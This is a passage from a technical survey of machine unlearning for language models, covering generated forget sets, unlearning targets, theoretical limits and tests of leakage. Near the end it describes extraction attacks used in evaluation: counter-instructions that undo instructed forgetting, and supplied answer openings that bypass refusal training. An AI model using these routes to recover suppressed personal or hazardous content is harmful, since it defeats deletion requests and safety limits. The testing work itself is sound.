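Zhu and colleagues also removed the intermediate steps and had GPT-4o-mini write chapters from the subject's name alone. The text became more repetitive on all three subjects. The average score fell from 17.8 to 14.2 on biosecurity and from 28.1 to 21.7 on Harry Potter, but only from 17.3 to 16.9 on cybersecurity. More varied text therefore seems to help more with some subjects than others.

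A model can write its own forget data instead of relying on a stronger outside model. In a test with RR, Mistral's own textbooks worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, although Llama 3 did worse with its own biosecurity textbooks. In *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), the model to be unlearned writes the whole forget set, so that the text reflects the model's own knowledge. It first proposes topics and writes about them, then answers further probes designed to bring out content that ordinary questions miss. The pipeline stops when new text adds little variety.

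With RMU on Llama 3, this forget set lowered biosecurity accuracy from 71.1% to 26.5%, compared with 28.4% for the expert-made set. Cybersecurity accuracy fell to 28.6% with this set and 26.3% with the expert-made one. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker cybersecurity result to the model's poorer knowledge of the subject. Their pipeline can also paraphrase a single statement that the model should forget, but somebody has to supply that statement.

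### Facts about a named person

For a private individual, a developer may have only a name. Kim and colleagues designed a pipeline called CONFS ("confession to forget set") for this situation:

1. The model lists everything it remembers about the person. CONFS repeats this request five times.
2. GPT-4o splits the claims into single facts, such as (Carmen Montenegro, genre, historical fiction).
3. CONFS asks the model follow-up questions about some of these facts. If the model has named a book, for example, the next question may be when it came out.
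4. GPT-4o turns each fact into a question and answer.
5. The model answers each question five more times, and another model estimates how likely each reply is to contradict the recorded answer. CONFS keeps the pair if the average is below 0.7.

This takes about four minutes per person. The last step checks the model for consistency, not accuracy. Kim and colleagues deliberately keep false statements that the model repeats, because it would keep making them to users.

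To see how much of the real forget set CONFS recovers, they applied it to 20 TOFU authors. GPT-4o judged whether the generated pairs expressed the same facts as the original ones:

| Forget set | Number of pairs | Original facts recovered | Pairs that match an original fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 400 | 98% | 98% |
| CONFS | 300 | 38% | 43% |
| CONFS without the consistency check | 757 | 38% | 23% |
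| RWKU's procedure | 4,000 | 16% | 26% |

The consistency check removed more than half of the pairs without losing any of the recovered facts. The figures somewhat understate how well CONFS performs, because many TOFU answers combine several facts that CONFS separates, and the judge gave no partial credit. In more than half of the misses, the generated set contained at least one of the facts.

Kim and colleagues then used each set for unlearning. These are the average probabilities that Llama 2 gave to correct answers about the 20 authors it should forget and about the authors it should keep:

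| Forget set | Gradient ascent: forget / keep | Gradient ascent with retain data: forget / keep | NPO: forget / keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Original pairs | 0.30 / 0.33 | 0.45 / 0.84 | 0.32 / 0.35 |
| CONFS | 0.37 / 0.62 | 0.52 / 0.78 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| RWKU's procedure | 0.39 / 0.37 | 0.63 / 0.77 | 0.63 / 0.58 |

Without retain data, CONFS preserved far more knowledge than the original pairs did. But in those runs, unlearning with the original pairs made the model forget the authors it should remember almost as completely as the ones it should forget. This may be because the original set is a third larger, so each pass through it updates the model more times. With retain data, the original pairs were better on both measures. CONFS is a useful substitute when the real data is missing, but these results are not a reason to prefer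 it to the real data.

The advantage over RWKU's procedure also nearly disappeared on real celebrities. After gradient ascent, the overlap with correct answers was 0.060 with CONFS and 0.065 with RWKU's forget set, and after NPO it was 0.080 with both. The model's training data probably contained so much about these people that either procedure elicited enough to train on.

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a name, but has the model generate new facts throughout training. In every round, the current model lists facts about the person, the original model checks them, and training makes the accepted ones less likely. A second loss does the same to longer descriptions that the original model wrote at the start.

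They compared this with gradient ascent on Wikipedia articles about 30 real people, testing only facts the model knew beforehand. Both approaches left Mistral unable to answer any questions about the person it was trained to forget. But after training on Wikipedia, the model could answer only 12.4% of the questions about other people, compared with 84.0% after training on its own text. Wikipedia articles contain facts the model may never have learned, and in Kim and colleagues' analysis of deletion requests, never-learned facts caused most of the damage to other knowledge. However, the two approaches also used different losses, so the source of the text may not explain the whole gap.

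### Behaviours and skills

Xie and colleagues use text generated by the model itself to remove behaviours and skills, such as toxic replies or the ability to write code. Their method, Reveal-and-Release, needs a set of prompts, retain data and an automatic way to score how relevant a text is. For toxicity, an existing classifier provides the score.

In the "reveal" stage, a search algorithm tries out different instructions and learns which ones produce useful text from the model. It rates the output by

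$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{v} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^{-1}$$

where τ is relevance, v is variety and α sets the balance between them. This is a weighted harmonic mean, so many copies of the same insult would get a poor score however toxic they were. For toxicity, the search produced 89,497 samples. For coding, it produced 1,009 solutions to exercises whose original data set has only 374 reference solutions.

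The "release" stage trains small add-on modules (LoRA) and uses them to adjust the model's weights. Ordinary training on toxic text produces a module F that would make the model more toxic, so subtracting F should make it less toxic. Another module, R, comes from training on retain data, and adding it restores some of the lost ability. If $W_0$ is the original set of weights, the weights after t further rounds are

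$$W_t = W_0 - \mu_0 F_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\lambda_i R_i - \mu_i F_i\right)$$

The multipliers μ and λ control the size of each step. Xie and colleagues choose μ so that the unwanted behaviour falls by at least 90% in a round or, failing that, by more than the useful abilities do. They choose λ to recover at least 95% of those abilities. Finding suitable values still takes trial and error.

One experiment tried to make Llama 3 8B stop recognising people's names in a text while still recognising organisations, places, dates and concepts. The table shows F1 scores, which are 1 if the model finds every name and nothing else:

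| Step | People (lower is better) | Organisations (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Subtract | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Add | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Subtract | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Add | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Subtract | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Add | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Subtract | 0.14 | 0.52 |

Each addition also restored some of the unwanted skill. In the first two rounds, the subtraction that followed removed more than the addition had restored, but in the third it removed less, so the score for people ended at 0.14 instead of 0.03. With a single subtraction, the model would have lost almost half of its ability to recognise organisations.

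Xie and colleagues also tested the benefit of self-generated text on its own. They subtracted a single module and chose its multiplier so that each version forgot roughly the same amount. On name recognition, the average score for the other four categories was 0.28 with self-generated text and 0.23 with external data. After all the rounds, it was 0.49, so most of the improvement on this task came from repeating the steps and training on retain data.

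The source of the text mattered more when unlearning toxicity. The measure of side effects here was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. It rose from 7.2 before unlearning to 7.8 with self-generated text and 10.4 with the original replies to the same prompts. The original replies also reduced toxicity slightly more, but probably not by enough to explain the difference in perplexity.

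The full method removed almost all of the model's ability to write code, lowering the share of exercises solved from 69% to 0.3%. Accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 74% to 65%, a considerable loss given that the retain set contained the same kind of problems.

Xie and colleagues consider the relevance score a mild requirement, since anyone testing the result needs one too. This is true of toxicity and code, but a score for someone's home address would have to include the address. The method is therefore better suited to behaviours that a general classifier can recognise.

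### Stand-ins for personal data

A developer may know that a model leaks phone numbers or email addresses but not whose they are. In *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) create stand-ins for such data. They train a second model, the inverter, to reconstruct a text from the next-token distribution that the original model produces after reading it. They then give the original model sentences with substitute personal details, and the inverter turns the resulting distributions into new text. Another language model marks the private details in this text.

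The unlearning step trains a LoRA module with the loss

$$J = \alpha L_{other} - \beta L_{private}$$

where $L_{private}$ is the average prediction error on the marked tokens and $L_{other}$ is the average error on the rest. Training therefore applies gradient ascent to the private details and ordinary training to the words around them. The words around them matter a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues applied gradient ascent to whole sentences instead, the perplexity of a 410-million-parameter model rose above 40,000, compared with 8.8 for the selective version at a similar level of leakage.

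For the main test, they put 500 texts containing personal details into the training data of Pythia, a family of small open models, repeating each one between 10 and 100 times. They compared the stand-ins with an oracle, which uses the same unlearning step but trains on the 500 original texts. For the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the results were:

| Measure | Before | Oracle | Stand-ins |
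|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with a leaked detail, general training data | 32.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Perplexity | 7.02 | 7.13 | 7.23 |
| Texts with a leaked detail, reasoning data | 50.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning accuracy | 79.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% |

The stand-ins did almost as well as the original texts, but the method still needs some data. Zhou and colleagues give the model sentences that reuse the templates of the original private texts with different names and numbers, and the inverter learns from a training corpus. A developer who has only the finished model would have to guess those templates, and the experiments don't show how much a wrong guess would affect the results.

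Such loose copies work surprisingly well. Zhou and colleagues accept the inverter if its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original text from 0 to 100, is above 15. As few as 100 stand-ins reduced leakage about as much as 500 did. The model may therefore be learning to avoid its most likely phone number or email address in a certain kind of sentence, rather than forgetting particular ones. That would be useful for privacy, but the model might also stop giving a company's public phone number, and neither perplexity nor the reasoning test would reveal this.

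Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on the original Pythia model without adding any private texts. Afterwards, the model completed sentences with different but equally plausible details. Without knowing which details were in the training data, one can't tell whether the model had leaked anything before or whether the replacements were harmless.

### False and missing facts

Generated text can be false, and training against a false answer can make the true one more likely. Suppose a model names Carmen Montenegro's genre as romance with a probability of 0.60, historical fiction (the true answer) with 0.25 and mystery with 0.15. If CONFS recorded "romance" as the answer, about two in five of the model's later replies would contradict it. That is below the limit of 0.7, so the pair would stay in the forget set. If training then removed "romance" and the other answers shared its probability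 in proportion, historical fiction would rise to 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.63. A limit below 0.4 would remove this pair. Kim and colleagues tried 0.5, which increased the share of correct pairs from 43% to 46% but lowered the share of recovered facts from 38% to 35%.

Missing facts are a more serious problem, because a model doesn't mention everything it knows when asked a general question about a person. Yamashita and colleagues tested their pipeline on facts that the model could state when asked directly, and it found only 38% of them with Mistral and 43% with Llama 3.1. PURGE's list of forbidden entities has the same weakness.

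Both models nevertheless lost all the facts in the test, including those the pipeline had missed. The longer descriptions seem to be responsible. When Yamashita and colleagues trained Mistral on the separate facts alone, it could still answer 24% of the questions about the person. Training it on the descriptions alone left it unable to answer any of them, but its accuracy on questions about other people dropped to 33%. A method can therefore remove unlisted facts by suppressing everything about a person, but this risks removing knowledge about other people too.

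Asking more specific questions helps. When Yamashita and colleagues supplied a list of relations, such as "place of birth" and "occupation", the pipeline found 88% of the facts with Mistral and 87% with Llama 3.1. Unlearning also preserved more knowledge about other people, with Llama 3.1 answering 86% of questions about them instead of 70%. The researchers doubt that anyone could define every relation in advance. But even a short list would be useful for a deletion request, because a person could ask a company to remove their address and employer without saying what these are.

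### A new store of sensitive text

All of these pipelines create a document that didn't exist before. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that CONFS could reveal sensitive information, though only what the model has already memorised. But a list of questions and answers about one person is much easier to misuse than the same facts spread across billions of parameters. If the answers are true, the list is also personal data, so the company is again storing what someone asked it to delete.

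A similar problem arises with dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues deliberately left the most hazardous material out of WMDP, but a pipeline that prompts a model to generate all it can about a subject has no such limit. The risk depends on which model generates the text. GPT-4o-mini's textbooks probably add little to what its users could already get, but probing a more capable unreleased model could produce much more dangerous text.

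Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the text for only a short time. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, unlearning took about ten minutes once the forget set was ready, so developers could delete the set within the hour. They could also keep the text on their own computers by using small open models instead of GPT-4o. When Kim and colleagues made this switch, the overall quality of the forget set fell only slightly, from 0.40 to between 0.37 and 0.38.

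By comparison, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, point out that companies often collect deletion requests for months and process them together. The original data remains exposed to theft and misuse for all that time. Their method, RELOAD, lets a company delete the data immediately and doesn't generate any text to replace it. The company instead saves the gradient of the loss on the full training set D when training ends. Because the total loss is a sum over the forget set and the retain set, subtraction gives the missing part:

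$$\nabla L(D_f) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(D_r)$$

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in this direction, resets the weights that seem most closely tied to the deleted data, and trains the model again on retain data. With Llama 2 7B, it removed knowledge of selected people or other entities in less than eight minutes, using under 0.025% of the retain set.

The company has to save the gradient before anyone asks for a deletion, so the method can't help with a finished model whose developer didn't save it. The saved gradient also contains some information about the deleted data. Newatia and colleagues argue that individual examples would be hard to reconstruct from a sum over the whole training set. That argument seems weaker against someone who also has the retain set, because they could subtract the retain set's gradient from the saved one and obtain the gradient of the deleted data alone.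 If only one person had asked for deletion, all the information in that gradient would be about them.

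## What should the model predict after it has forgotten?

A developer who has a forget set, real or generated, still has to decide what the model should output in place of the forgotten content. LEAF-OPD trains the model to refuse, Unilogit lowers the memorised token's probability to that of an average token, and PMC rewards almost any answer that differs from the original.

Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, argue that all such targets are stand-ins for the real goal, which is to match what a retrained model would predict, and that a refusal or a low probability does so only in special cases.

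### When a stand-in is exact

| Stand-in | What the training aims for | Exact only if a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nearly all probability on "I don't know" or similar | would refuse too |
| Uniform | Equal probability for every candidate answer | would have no preference |
| Suppression | Very little probability on a chosen set of answers | would almost never give those answers |
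| Retention | The original model's predictions on retain questions | would answer as the original did |

The target is the retrained model, which guesses Carmen Montenegro's genre and is right a quarter of the time. Refusing to answer and never answering "Historical" both miss that target. Giving the four genres equal probabilities comes close, with a KL divergence of only 0.03, but giving all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary equal probabilities would produce gibberish.

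Suppressing an address gives nearly the same result as retraining without the forget set, since a model that had never seen the address would have almost no chance of guessing it. The results differ most for facts that are easy to guess, such as a genre or a yes-or-no answer, and for facts that other training data supports. If a book review outside the forget set mentions Montenegro's historical novels, a retrained model could still predict her genre.

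### Too few answers or too many

If an unlearning method suppresses only "historical fiction", the model can still output "period fiction". Enlarging the set of suppressed answers to cover paraphrases also brings in answers that a retrained model would sometimes give. Cong and colleagues call this the suppression-scope dilemma. BS-S adds the model's own likely answers to the forget set, which reduces the risk of leaks but increases the risk of suppressing too much.

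A short proof shows how much error this causes. Let $p_R$ be the retrained model's distribution over answers, π the unlearned model's, and A the set of suppressed answers. A retrained model would give A a total probability of ρ, and training leaves it at most a. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers B. Since A is one such set,

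$$TV(p_R, \pi) = \max_B |p_R(B) - \pi(B)| \;\ge\; p_R(A) - \pi(A) \;\ge\; \rho - a$$

A similar bound holds for the KL divergence, because sorting all answers into two groups, inside A and outside it, can't make two distributions look more different than they are. If a is smaller than ρ,

$$D_{KL}(p_R \,\|\, \pi) \ge \rho \log\frac{\rho}{a} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-a}$$

Suppose that a retrained model would output "historical fiction" or a paraphrase of it with probability 0.30, and that the unlearned model does so with probability 0.05. The total variation distance between their output distributions is then at least 0.25, and the KL divergence is at least 0.30 ln 6 + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.95) ≈ 0.538 − 0.214 ≈ 0.32 nats.

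Refusal training suppresses every answer that isn't a refusal. If a retrained model would refuse 10% of the time and training raises the refusal rate to 95%, then ρ is 0.90, a is 0.05 and the distance is at least 0.85. This helps explain LEAF-OPD's very low forget quality with 20 authors.

The bounds hold however the training distributes the remaining probability, so no loss function that has to meet the same limit can avoid them. For a fact that nobody could guess and no other data supports, ρ is close to zero and the bounds are weak.

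### Subtracting what the forget set contributed

Cong and colleagues propose to correct the original model's predictions instead of choosing a target for them. If $p_D$ is the original model's distribution, the forget set's contribution to an answer y is

$$\Delta(y) = \log p_D(y) - \log p_R(y)$$

By definition, subtracting Δ from $\log p_D$ gives the retrained model's prediction. The hard part is estimating Δ without a retrained model.

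Their method, EASE, does this with two small assistant models, each made from some of the original model's layers with added LoRA modules. It first picks out the retain questions closest in meaning to the forget questions. The deletion assistant then learns the answers to the forget questions and to these similar retain questions, while the compensation assistant learns only the answers to the similar retain questions. Each also learns to give all tokens equal probability on the remaining data, which for the compensation assistant includes the forget set.

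When a user asks a question, EASE combines the logits of all three models:

$$z_{EASE} = z - \beta^- z^- + \beta^+ z^+$$

Here $z^-$ comes from the deletion assistant and $z^+$ from the compensation assistant, and the two weights β are often 0.8. Suppose the original model's logits are 4, 2, 1 and 1 for Montenegro's genre, and 4 for the right genre and 1 for the other three when the question is about a retained romance author. The deletion assistant gives the right genre 4 and the others 1 in both cases. The compensation assistant does the same for the romance author, but gives every genre 1 for Montenegro. The probabilities of the right genre are then:

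| Question about | Original model | Deletion assistant only | Both assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro (forget) | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Romance author (retain) | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.87 |

The assistants have learned the same thing about the romance author, so they cancel each other out. They differ on Montenegro, where the correction brings the model close to the retrained model's 0.25.

Cong and colleagues prove that small errors in the correction change the model's probabilities only slightly. If the correction is off by at most ε for every answer, apart from a constant that all answers share, each answer's probability is within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of the retrained model's. With ε at 0.1, that factor is 1.22. But measuring ε requires the retrained model, and EASE is meant to avoid retraining.

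### How closely EASE matches a retrained model

On TOFU, EASE had the highest combined score for forgetting and utility in five of the six main settings. These are the results for forgetting 20 authors with Llama 2. ULD is an earlier method that subtracts the logits of a single assistant:

| Method | Combined score | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | near 0 | 0.56 |
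| EASE | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ULD | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| BS-S | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Retrained model | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

A more direct test compared each unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a retrained model for 10 authors. The KL divergence between the two distributions of log truth ratios was 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for ULD and 0.268 for SimNPO. The confidence intervals for EASE and ULD overlap, so there is only weak evidence that EASE is closer to the retrained model than ULD is.

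Some of the answers also look like a retrained model's guesses. When asked to name a leadership writer born in Taipei on May 11, 1991, the original model correctly answered Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The retrained model guessed Chien-Ming Li, and EASE guessed Chien-Ming Lin.

On MUSE, EASE matched the retrained model well in one respect and badly in others:

| Measure | Before | EASE | SimNPO | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
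| News, wording to forget | 57.9 | 13.1 | 46.1 | 20.2 |
| News, knowledge to forget | 64.4 | 32.3 | 60.4 | 31.7 |
| News, knowledge to retain | 55.5 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 56.0 |
| Books, knowledge to forget | 47.1 | 6.0 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| Books, knowledge to retain | 69.1 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 68.7 |

By Cong and colleagues' own standard, EASE's score of 6.0 on the Harry Potter books is worse than 30.1, although benchmarks usually count the lower score as better. A retrained model would still answer many of these questions, and SimNPO matches that model almost exactly. EASE has suppressed far too much, which is the mistake Cong and colleagues warn about.

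The amount of suppression depends on the weights. For the news articles, Cong and colleagues set both to 1.3, and the score for knowledge to forget was 32.3. With weights of 0.8, it was 40.7. Without a retrained model, a developer has no obvious way to tell which setting is right.

The choice of similar retain questions matters even more. With 10 authors to forget, Cong and colleagues normally select 40 from a pool of 200. When they selected 20 or 80 instead, the combined score fell from 0.56 to 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. Enlarging the pool to 500 lowered it to 0.22, even though the selected questions were then closer in meaning to the forget set. These results suggest that performance is sensitive to the chosen settings, although Cong and colleagues describe it as stable around them. The score for the usual settings also varies, from 0.56 to 0.64, across their experiments.

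EASE's clearest advantage is on questions that mix forgotten and retained facts. Cong and colleagues wrote prompts that each combined a question about an author to forget with one about an author to keep. In one example, they asked which award Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won and for which book, and whether Jane Morrison had used a pseudonym. NPO's response was a refusal to discuss Al-Kuwaiti and didn't address the question about Morrison. EASE's response gave a made-up prize and book for Al-Kuwaiti and the correct answer about Morrison. Over 232 such prompts, EASE's answers overlapped less with the facts to forget (0.245) than those of ULD (0.315) or the retrained model (0.282). They also kept slightly more of the retained facts than either.

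Cong and colleagues' critique also applies to methods without labels, but their remedy needs labels. The deletion assistant has to learn the undesirable responses, along with two paraphrases of each, and both assistants need labelled retain data (400 examples for the largest TOFU task). Running the assistants also increases the computation needed for every answer by more than half.

### Far from one distribution and close to another

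Comparing a model with a retrained one isn't the only way to define the goal in terms of distributions. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, start from a distribution of unwanted data, $p_1$, and a distribution of data to keep, $p_2$. They look for an edited distribution p that satisfies

$$D_{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \ge \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad D_{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \le \varepsilon$$

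so that p is at least α away from the unwanted data and at most ε away from the rest. Neither condition mentions a particular answer.

Take two bell curves (normal distributions) with a variance of 1, where the unwanted data has a mean of 0 and the wanted data a mean of 2. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their means:

| Mean of p | Distance from unwanted data | Distance from wanted data |
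|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A mean of 1 is a poor choice because a mean of 2 is both further from the unwanted data and closer to the wanted data. Moving past 2 gets further from the unwanted data, but also further from the wanted data. If K is the distance between the two original distributions (2 in this case), Allouah and colleagues show that for any α ≥ K, the smallest possible ε is $(\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{K})^2$.

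A model trained only on the wanted data would have a mean of 2. The definition also permits a mean of 3 if ε is at least 0.5, so the only limit on forgetting is the damage it does to the wanted data. The definition is closer to Yao and colleagues' goal for harmful replies than to the goal of matching a retrained model.

Allouah and colleagues use the definition to decide which training examples to delete before training a new model. Unwanted examples that resemble the wanted data have little effect on the result, so they delete the most dissimilar ones first. They measured what share of the unwanted data they had to delete to halve its influence. For real data, this means halving the new model's ability to recognise the unwanted category:

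| Data to forget | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve close to the wanted one | 65% | 18% |
| Bell curve far from the wanted one | 65% | 50% |
| Profane comments | 100% | 85% |
| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% |
| Pictures of cats | 80% | 50% |

Accuracy on the other nine kinds of pictures stayed around 82%. The savings on the text data are modest. All these experiments used small classifiers that Allouah and colleagues could easily retrain, rather than language models. Deleting half the cat pictures also wouldn't satisfy someone who had asked for the other half to be deleted. The approach suits a developer who wants to weaken a category, and it needs examples of both kinds of data but no undesirable responses.

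They guarantee that the new model's prediction loss on unwanted data rises by at least α minus the divergence between the inputs alone. But this guaranteed increase can shrink to zero if profane comments differ from other comments mainly in their words, rather than in how the words relate to the labels.

### What a model must remember in order to forget

Many methods without labels also try to do without retain data. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show that it is sometimes impossible to match a retrained model using only the trained model and the forget set. They call this setting forget-only unlearning.

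Their simplest example is a program that learns a threshold from points on a line, some of which are labelled positive. The program stores only the leftmost positive point. Suppose one data set has positive points at 3 and 4, and another has them at 3 and 9. Both produce the same model, a threshold of 3. If someone asks to delete the point at 3, retraining would give 4 for the first data set and 9 for the second. The unlearning method receives the same model and request in both cases, so it can't determine which answer is right.

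Radić and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Suppose that N data sets produce the same trained model, but that deleting the same examples should lead to N clearly different models. Let ε be the largest Rényi divergence (a relative of the KL divergence) that the guarantee allows between the unlearned and the retrained model. For each data set, draw a region around the correct retrained model so that no two regions overlap, and let u be the probability that the correct result falls outside its region. The method has only one output distribution for all N cases. To stay within ε of every correct result, it has to give each region a probability of at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(1-u)^{1/\gamma}$, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the exact divergence. These N probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

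$$\varepsilon \ge \log N + \frac{1}{\gamma}\log(1-u)$$

When u is small, the lower bound on ε is about log N, where N is the number of possible data sets. With 1,000 possible data sets, ε has to be at least 6.9, which corresponds to a method that gives each of 1,000 candidates equal probability. A method could meet the ε requirement trivially by always returning the same model, so the theorem also requires the output to stay close to the original model when there is nothing to delete. For the linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, and no finite ε works for every data set.

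To avoid this problem, the model must store more information about its training data. Suppose the threshold program learns from 1,000 points on a line with 1,024,000 positions. On the data sets that Radić and colleagues construct, the ordinary model contains log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of information about its data. To support deletions of up to 100 points with almost no error, it would have to contain about 1,000 bits. In another of their examples, the data sets cancel out so that ordinary training always produces the same model, which therefore contains no information about them. Yet deleting a single example should change the result.

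Methods that use only questions or a name have even less information than the forget set provides, so the same limits apply unless they also use retain data. A forget set generated by the model doesn't help, because it contains no information about the training data that wasn't already in the model. RELOAD avoids these limits because it also has a saved gradient and retain data.

It is unclear how much this result matters in practice for language models. Radić and colleagues prove that no forget-only method can work for every data set when the model has stored too little, but a method may still work for a particular model and request. For example, SHRED uses no separate retain set, yet in most of its tests the model forgot roughly as much as a retrained one. Large language models also memorise a lot of their training data. Nobody knows whether a method can use this memorised data to provide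 a guarantee, and Radić and colleagues haven't calculated their bounds for such models.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about models trained in several stages, as most chat models are. A method can't match a retrained model if it uses only gradients from the forget set and doesn't know the order in which the model learned its data. The alternatives are to give up that goal or to add retain data, though the amount needed tends to grow with the complexity of the data.

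### Does the model have to match a retrained one?

*Position* (2026) argues against giving up the retrained-model standard, at least under the name "unlearning". It accepts that retraining a large model is often impossible, but holds that the goal is still right, even if it is difficult to reach. It argues that researchers without a retrained model should justify a substitute or call their aim something else, such as non-disclosure. Otherwise, a company could claim that its model had unlearned someone's data after showing only that the model no longer repeats it in certain tests.

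Classifying methods by their intention doesn't settle what the model should predict. Ren and colleagues divide methods into those intended to remove the data's influence and those intended to suppress the output. They put gradient ascent in the removal group, even though Yao and colleagues had used it without trying to match a retrained model.

Some requests have no retrained model to use as a target. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a request may name a fact or an ability without identifying any training data, and that the relevant records may be unknown. If the request were to forget viral genetics, for example, somebody would have to find every document the model learned it from before retraining a reference model without them.

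Scholten and colleagues defend stopping the output as a more direct and measurable goal than matching a retrained model. Even a perfectly retrained model might give the unwanted answer, because it can infer information that was never in its training data from other facts. They also object to using a single retrained model as the reference, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data can produce substantially different models. They don't dismiss the stricter goal, but they argue that a model hasn't reached it if it still leaks the information when someone samples many answers, whatever its benchmark score. They also say there is no reliable test yet of whether their own unlearned models are closer to a retrained one.

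What the model should predict probably depends on why the data is being deleted. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) associates privacy with behaving as if the model had never seen the exact data, and copyright and safety with erasing everything that could be learned from it. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't fit every privacy request. If someone's address also appears in a directory outside the forget set, a model retrained without the forget set would still reveal it, which would hardly satisfy the person who asked for the deletion. For that person, suppressing the address is the right aim, however much the model's predictions then differ from the retrained model's.

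The retrained model is a better standard when the forget set overlaps with knowledge that other people need, or when an unusually low probability could reveal the answer. Even then, copying its predictions exactly may be a bad idea, because a retrained model guesses when it lacks a fact, as EASE did when it made up a prize for Al-Kuwaiti. A made-up prize does no harm to a fictional author, but when the question is about a real person, a refusal is usually better than a plausible falsehood.

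## Is the knowledge removed, or only the answer?

A model can correctly refuse to answer a question and still store the answer. Most benchmarks pose each question once and score the model's most likely answer, so their results don't show whether the fact is gone or the model has only stopped stating it in that situation. The difference matters to someone whose address the model might reveal on the fiftieth attempt. It matters even more if a developer publishes the model's weights, because other people can then train the model further and may recover the fact.

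### Many answers to the same question

Suppose a model reveals Carmen Montenegro's genre in 1% of its answers. A single answer will probably look safe, but the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Scholten and colleagues tested whether unlearned models still reveal the true answers by sampling 100 responses to each TOFU question the model should have forgotten. They measured how much each response overlapped with the true answer, then averaged the highest overlap for each question to get a worst-case score. Models trained with PMC, which uses a model's own sampled answers as training data, leaked much less than models trained with most other methods, as did models fine-tuned on a fixed refusal.

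In another test, they supplied the opening words of an answer and let the model continue. PMC still leaked little, but the model trained on a fixed refusal leaked a lot. Refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins. Suppose the model starts with a refusal 99.9% of the time, but names the true genre 80% of the time once it has started an ordinary answer (the numbers are invented):

| Test | Chance of a leak |
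|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.08% |
| At least one of 100 sampled answers | about 8% |
| One answer with a supplied opening | 80% |

Pang and colleagues found the same weakness in their instructed teachers, whose corrections were large at the first token and small afterwards. Scholten and colleagues attribute PMC's better result to training on newly sampled answers in every epoch, which keeps the model from learning one fixed sentence that a different opening can bypass.

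If none of 100 answers to a question leaks, we can be 95% confident only that the leak rate for that question is below about 3%. The worst-case overlap would be above zero even for a model that had never learned the facts, because the closest of 100 guesses will share some words with the truth. Scholten and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and leave relearning and adversarial attacks to future work.

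### Counter-instructions and changed formats

DUET trains a model to respond as an instructed copy of itself would. Zhong and colleagues checked whether telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions would undo the forgetting. They used the same 500 Harry Potter questions and overlap score as in their main test:

| Model | Normal questions | With a counter-instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.99 | 40.59 |
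| Original, instructed to forget | 4.52 | 37.62 |
| DUET | 5.98 | 7.27 |

The instructed model recovered nearly everything, while DUET hardly changed. This confirms that training has moved the effect of the instruction into the weights. But the test is much easier for DUET, because its prompt contains no instruction to override. The test also doesn't show that the content of the books is gone from the weights. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a model may refuse on the surface while keeping the knowledge, and that existing attacks can't fully settle whether the knowledge remains.

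As described earlier, DUET's forgetting also carried over when the model had to continue passages instead of answering questions, though at some cost to general knowledge. Zhong and colleagues gave other methods the same test, with 100 passages about Harry Potter and 100 about general subjects:

| Method | Harry Potter, questions | Harry Potter, passages | Retained, questions | Retained, passages |
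|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 39.99 | 26.48 | 84.29 | 65.75 |
| DUET | 5.98 | 7.14 | 78.33 | 55.26 |
| DUET trained on statements | – | 1.58 | – | 67.19 |
| NPO | 26.83 | 4.82 | 69.69 | 50.16 |
| SimNPO | 21.41 | 31.29 | 43.09 | 64.72 |
| FLAT | 0.64 | 0.75 | 58.33 | 1.98 |
| Refusal training | 37.75 | 35.67 | 75.32 | 70.39 |

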